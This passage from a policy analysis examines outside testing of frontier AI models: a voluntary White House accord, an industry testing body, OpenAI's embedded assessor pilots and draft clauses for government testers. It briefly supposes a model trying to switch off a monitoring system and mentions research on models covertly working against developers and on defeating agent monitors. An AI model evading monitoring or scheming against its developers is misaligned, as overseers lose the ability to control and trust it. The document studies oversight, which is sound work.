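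The document is two pages long, including the signatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
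- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Nobody is responsible for enforcing these commitments. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. The FTC might treat it as deception if a company told customers it had passed an independent audit that never took place. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired a lenient auditor and truthfully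 reported the result.

For CAISI, the main problem is that none of the four layers involves a government tester. A company could refuse CAISI its next model and still keep every promise in the accord. An outside audit might even make refusal easier, since the company could point to it when customers asked who had checked the model. The accord also doesn't specify who appoints the auditor, so the company presumably chooses, as polluting factories did in Gujarat.

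The accord still has some value for outside testing. All six companies have publicly conceded that their own checks aren't enough, which will make it awkward for them to oppose a law on principle. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing these models unanswered.

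### A standards body run by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a testing body modelled on FINRA, the American brokers' regulator. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

A body of this kind could give every member the same tests, deadlines and publication rules. No single company could punish it easily, because it could still test the other members' models and would presumably still collect their fees. But it would depend on the members as a group, who could cut its budget, replace its managers or rewrite its rules if they all thought its reports were too harsh.

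FINRA has two protections that a voluntary AI body would lack. American law generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Until Hassabis's scheme became mandatory, members could leave, so it would face the same risk of unravelling as the one in the illustration.

Elon Musk suggested that developers test each other's models before release, and he wanted "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to join in. Rivals have the skills to do this and no obvious reason to overlook problems. But they have a reason to exaggerate the problems they find, and two companies that test each other repeatedly might learn to be lenient. Few developers would want a competitor to examine an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

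American, British and EU law restrict agreements between competitors that harm competition, which limits how far developers can organise joint agreements themselves. Companies that agree to take the same safety test probably face a fairly low legal risk, especially if smaller rivals can take it on equal terms. The risk would be greater if they agreed when to launch their models, shared commercial plans or used the test to keep out a newcomer. The same laws might discourage them from jointly boycotting a tester, but coordination would be hard to prove if each company gave its own reason for leaving.

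The safest arrangement is for the government to write common terms and for each developer to deal with the institute separately, so that no company sees a rival's plans. The US Defense Production Act also lets the government approve some voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Nobody appears to have used this provision for AI testing.

Even a well-designed body would mostly produce information. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

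### What OpenAI's embedded assessors received

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to give outside evaluators working inside them "employee-like access", so that the evaluators could check whether a company was following its own safety practices. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do so.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It said the work also supported its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four organisations received quite different terms:

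| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits on access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | That one run, in the first phase | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
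| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms give unwelcome findings the most protection. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how any redaction affects its conclusions.

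Suppose Apollo found that a model had tried to switch off a monitoring system in 12 internal tasks. OpenAI could not ask Apollo to drop the finding just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to remove the transcripts because they revealed how the monitor worked. Readers would then learn that the model had tried to evade monitoring, and that Apollo had evidence it could not publish. That is far better than publishing nothing, but a sceptic could dismiss the finding as unsupported. Almost everything inside a developer is confidential in some sense, so OpenAI will almost always have a reason other than embarrassment to ask for a redaction.

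Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation, such as that the company abandoned a worrying test, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. OpenAI may also withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it agreed not to withhold material merely because it might be unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

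*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's conditions in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read models' full reasoning and many transcripts of earlier training and tests. They can request more access. OpenAI may refuse, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

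The ban on reporting about internal models would be a serious defect in a government agreement, because an institute most needs access to unreleased models. A developer could also avoid publicity for a troubling model by never releasing it and continuing to use it internally, although the board committee would know about it.

Neither METR nor Transluce accepts payment for this kind of work. However, OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs, and METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that developers have given METR access to their models and free use of them. Like AISI and CAISI, both depend on developers more for access than for income.

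Control over an assessment's scope may matter as much as control over the report's text, because an agreement can protect the text and still exclude the most important question. OpenAI acknowledged in its post that METR's first assessment was narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed. Scope was also limited in an earlier case, when METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, for dangerous abilities. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a recommendation was in scope only if, among other things, the company could carry it out within 14 business days. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

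#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics argue that OpenAI did not deliver what Altman promised. An employee can read internal Slack messages and ask a colleague in another team for help. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four assessors has Slack and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If a person whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce wrote that its own access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

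The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots but noted that none involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could dictate different terms to each assessor.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired were harsher. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Their dispute with OpenAI is a reason for some caution, but the published terms support their main point. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI ostensibly fired them over how they had shared information during an outside safety collaboration.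 Whether or not the firings were justified, remaining staff may now be warier of talking to assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can seek official statements about things they learn informally. OpenAI has good reasons for some of the limits, because a careless outsider with full access could leak the weights or help someone break in. But those risks don't explain why OpenAI should keep its own safety commitments outside the scope of all four assessments.

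EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo believed OpenAI had narrowed the pilot so much that it might not be able to reach a conclusion. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said the company was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes is a small outlet, so its account needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Apollo publicly criticised a developer while it needed that developer's cooperation, which is some evidence that dependence does not always silence a tester. Apollo had negotiated the right to explain its limits before it started, but that right did not get it wider access.

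#### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic made its promise first, but OpenAI seems to have acted first, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, which makes the terms of the two programmes hard to compare. Anthropic has done related work with METR, which reviewed several of its risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026 and tried to defeat the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic's terms for METR's later investigation of its testing incidents let employees share confidential information, and they look more generous than OpenAI's approved list. But that investigation was short and limited to particular incidents, so it did not give METR the continuing view of how the company works that an employee would have.

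Both companies chose their assessors and negotiated with each one separately. Assessors could strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum terms and refusing work that doesn't meet them. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard on operating conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe the conditions it worked under. If leading assessors treated such a standard as a minimum, a developer would gain less by looking for the most accommodating assessor. AISI and CAISI could likewise publish a common set of minimum terms.

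### Clauses for a government tester

The draft clauses below, written for this reference, adapt the best of these terms to a government institute:

| Clause | Draft wording | Dependence it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | The institute may publish its findings from the day of release. The developer has ten working days before publication to point out errors, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. It may not seek a change because a finding is unfavourable. | On the developer's approval of the report |
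| Public notice | If a developer refuses, delays or cuts short access to a model, the institute will announce this when any customer receives the model. | On the developer or the press to reveal that a test did not happen |
| Equal terms | Every developer accepts the same duties. Each will offer the institute any version it gives another outside tester, at the same time. | On staying in one developer's favour to get what other testers get |
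| Minimum testing period | The institute has at least 20 working days before release, starting when it confirms that the model works properly. | On the developer's goodwill over the timetable |

An agreement that gives the institute the right to publish should also name someone to settle disputes. If the developer calls a passage a trade secret and the institute disagrees, a reviewer who has security clearance and doesn't need access to the developer's future models should decide within a few days. Otherwise the developer could delay a report by objecting to every page. The institute should also state in the report how much it removed and whether this affected its conclusions, as METR did. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, already listed publishing without a developer's approval among the arrangements that might apply to outside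 evaluators.

A public notice would stop people from mistaking silence for a good result. Apollo Research already does something similar in *Scheming research*, which lists the models Apollo has examined and records that it declined to provide a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Under the draft clause, AISI would have announced on 1 September that it had not received Mythos 5.1, so the public would not have had to learn this from a newspaper. The notice should also cover late or faulty versions, which are the more likely forms of reprisal. Publishing it only once a customer has the model keeps unannounced products secret.

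Equal terms alone would let a developer withhold access from everyone, just as the fair disclosure rule lets a company tell stock analysts nothing, so the agreement also needs a minimum access period and a definition of access that includes models with reduced safeguards. The equal-terms clause would need an exception for classified tests that only a developer's home government can run. If that government barred foreign access, the public notice could at least state that AISI had not received the model.

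A minimum of twenty working days is demanding but not unrealistic. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before release, the answers included more than two weeks and more than three weeks. Developers that release models every few weeks would object to waiting four weeks each time. The institute could waive the period for minor upgrades, provided it published the waiver and applied the same test to every company.

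An institute can carry out the publication and notice clauses even if the developer stops cooperating. The other two clauses require the developer to act, so they should be in a binding contract, which Britain's memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are not. A court would seldom intervene before a launch, but the prospect of damages might deter a developer from handing over a model only three days before release.

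The right to publish also has to bind the institute's own government, since a developer's promise would not have stopped the White House from halting CAISI's reports. Ministers could commit to letting the institute decide what to publish, with a narrow exception for national security and a public record of each time they used it. It would be safest to put this commitment in statute, since a later minister could quietly drop a commitment made only in a policy document.
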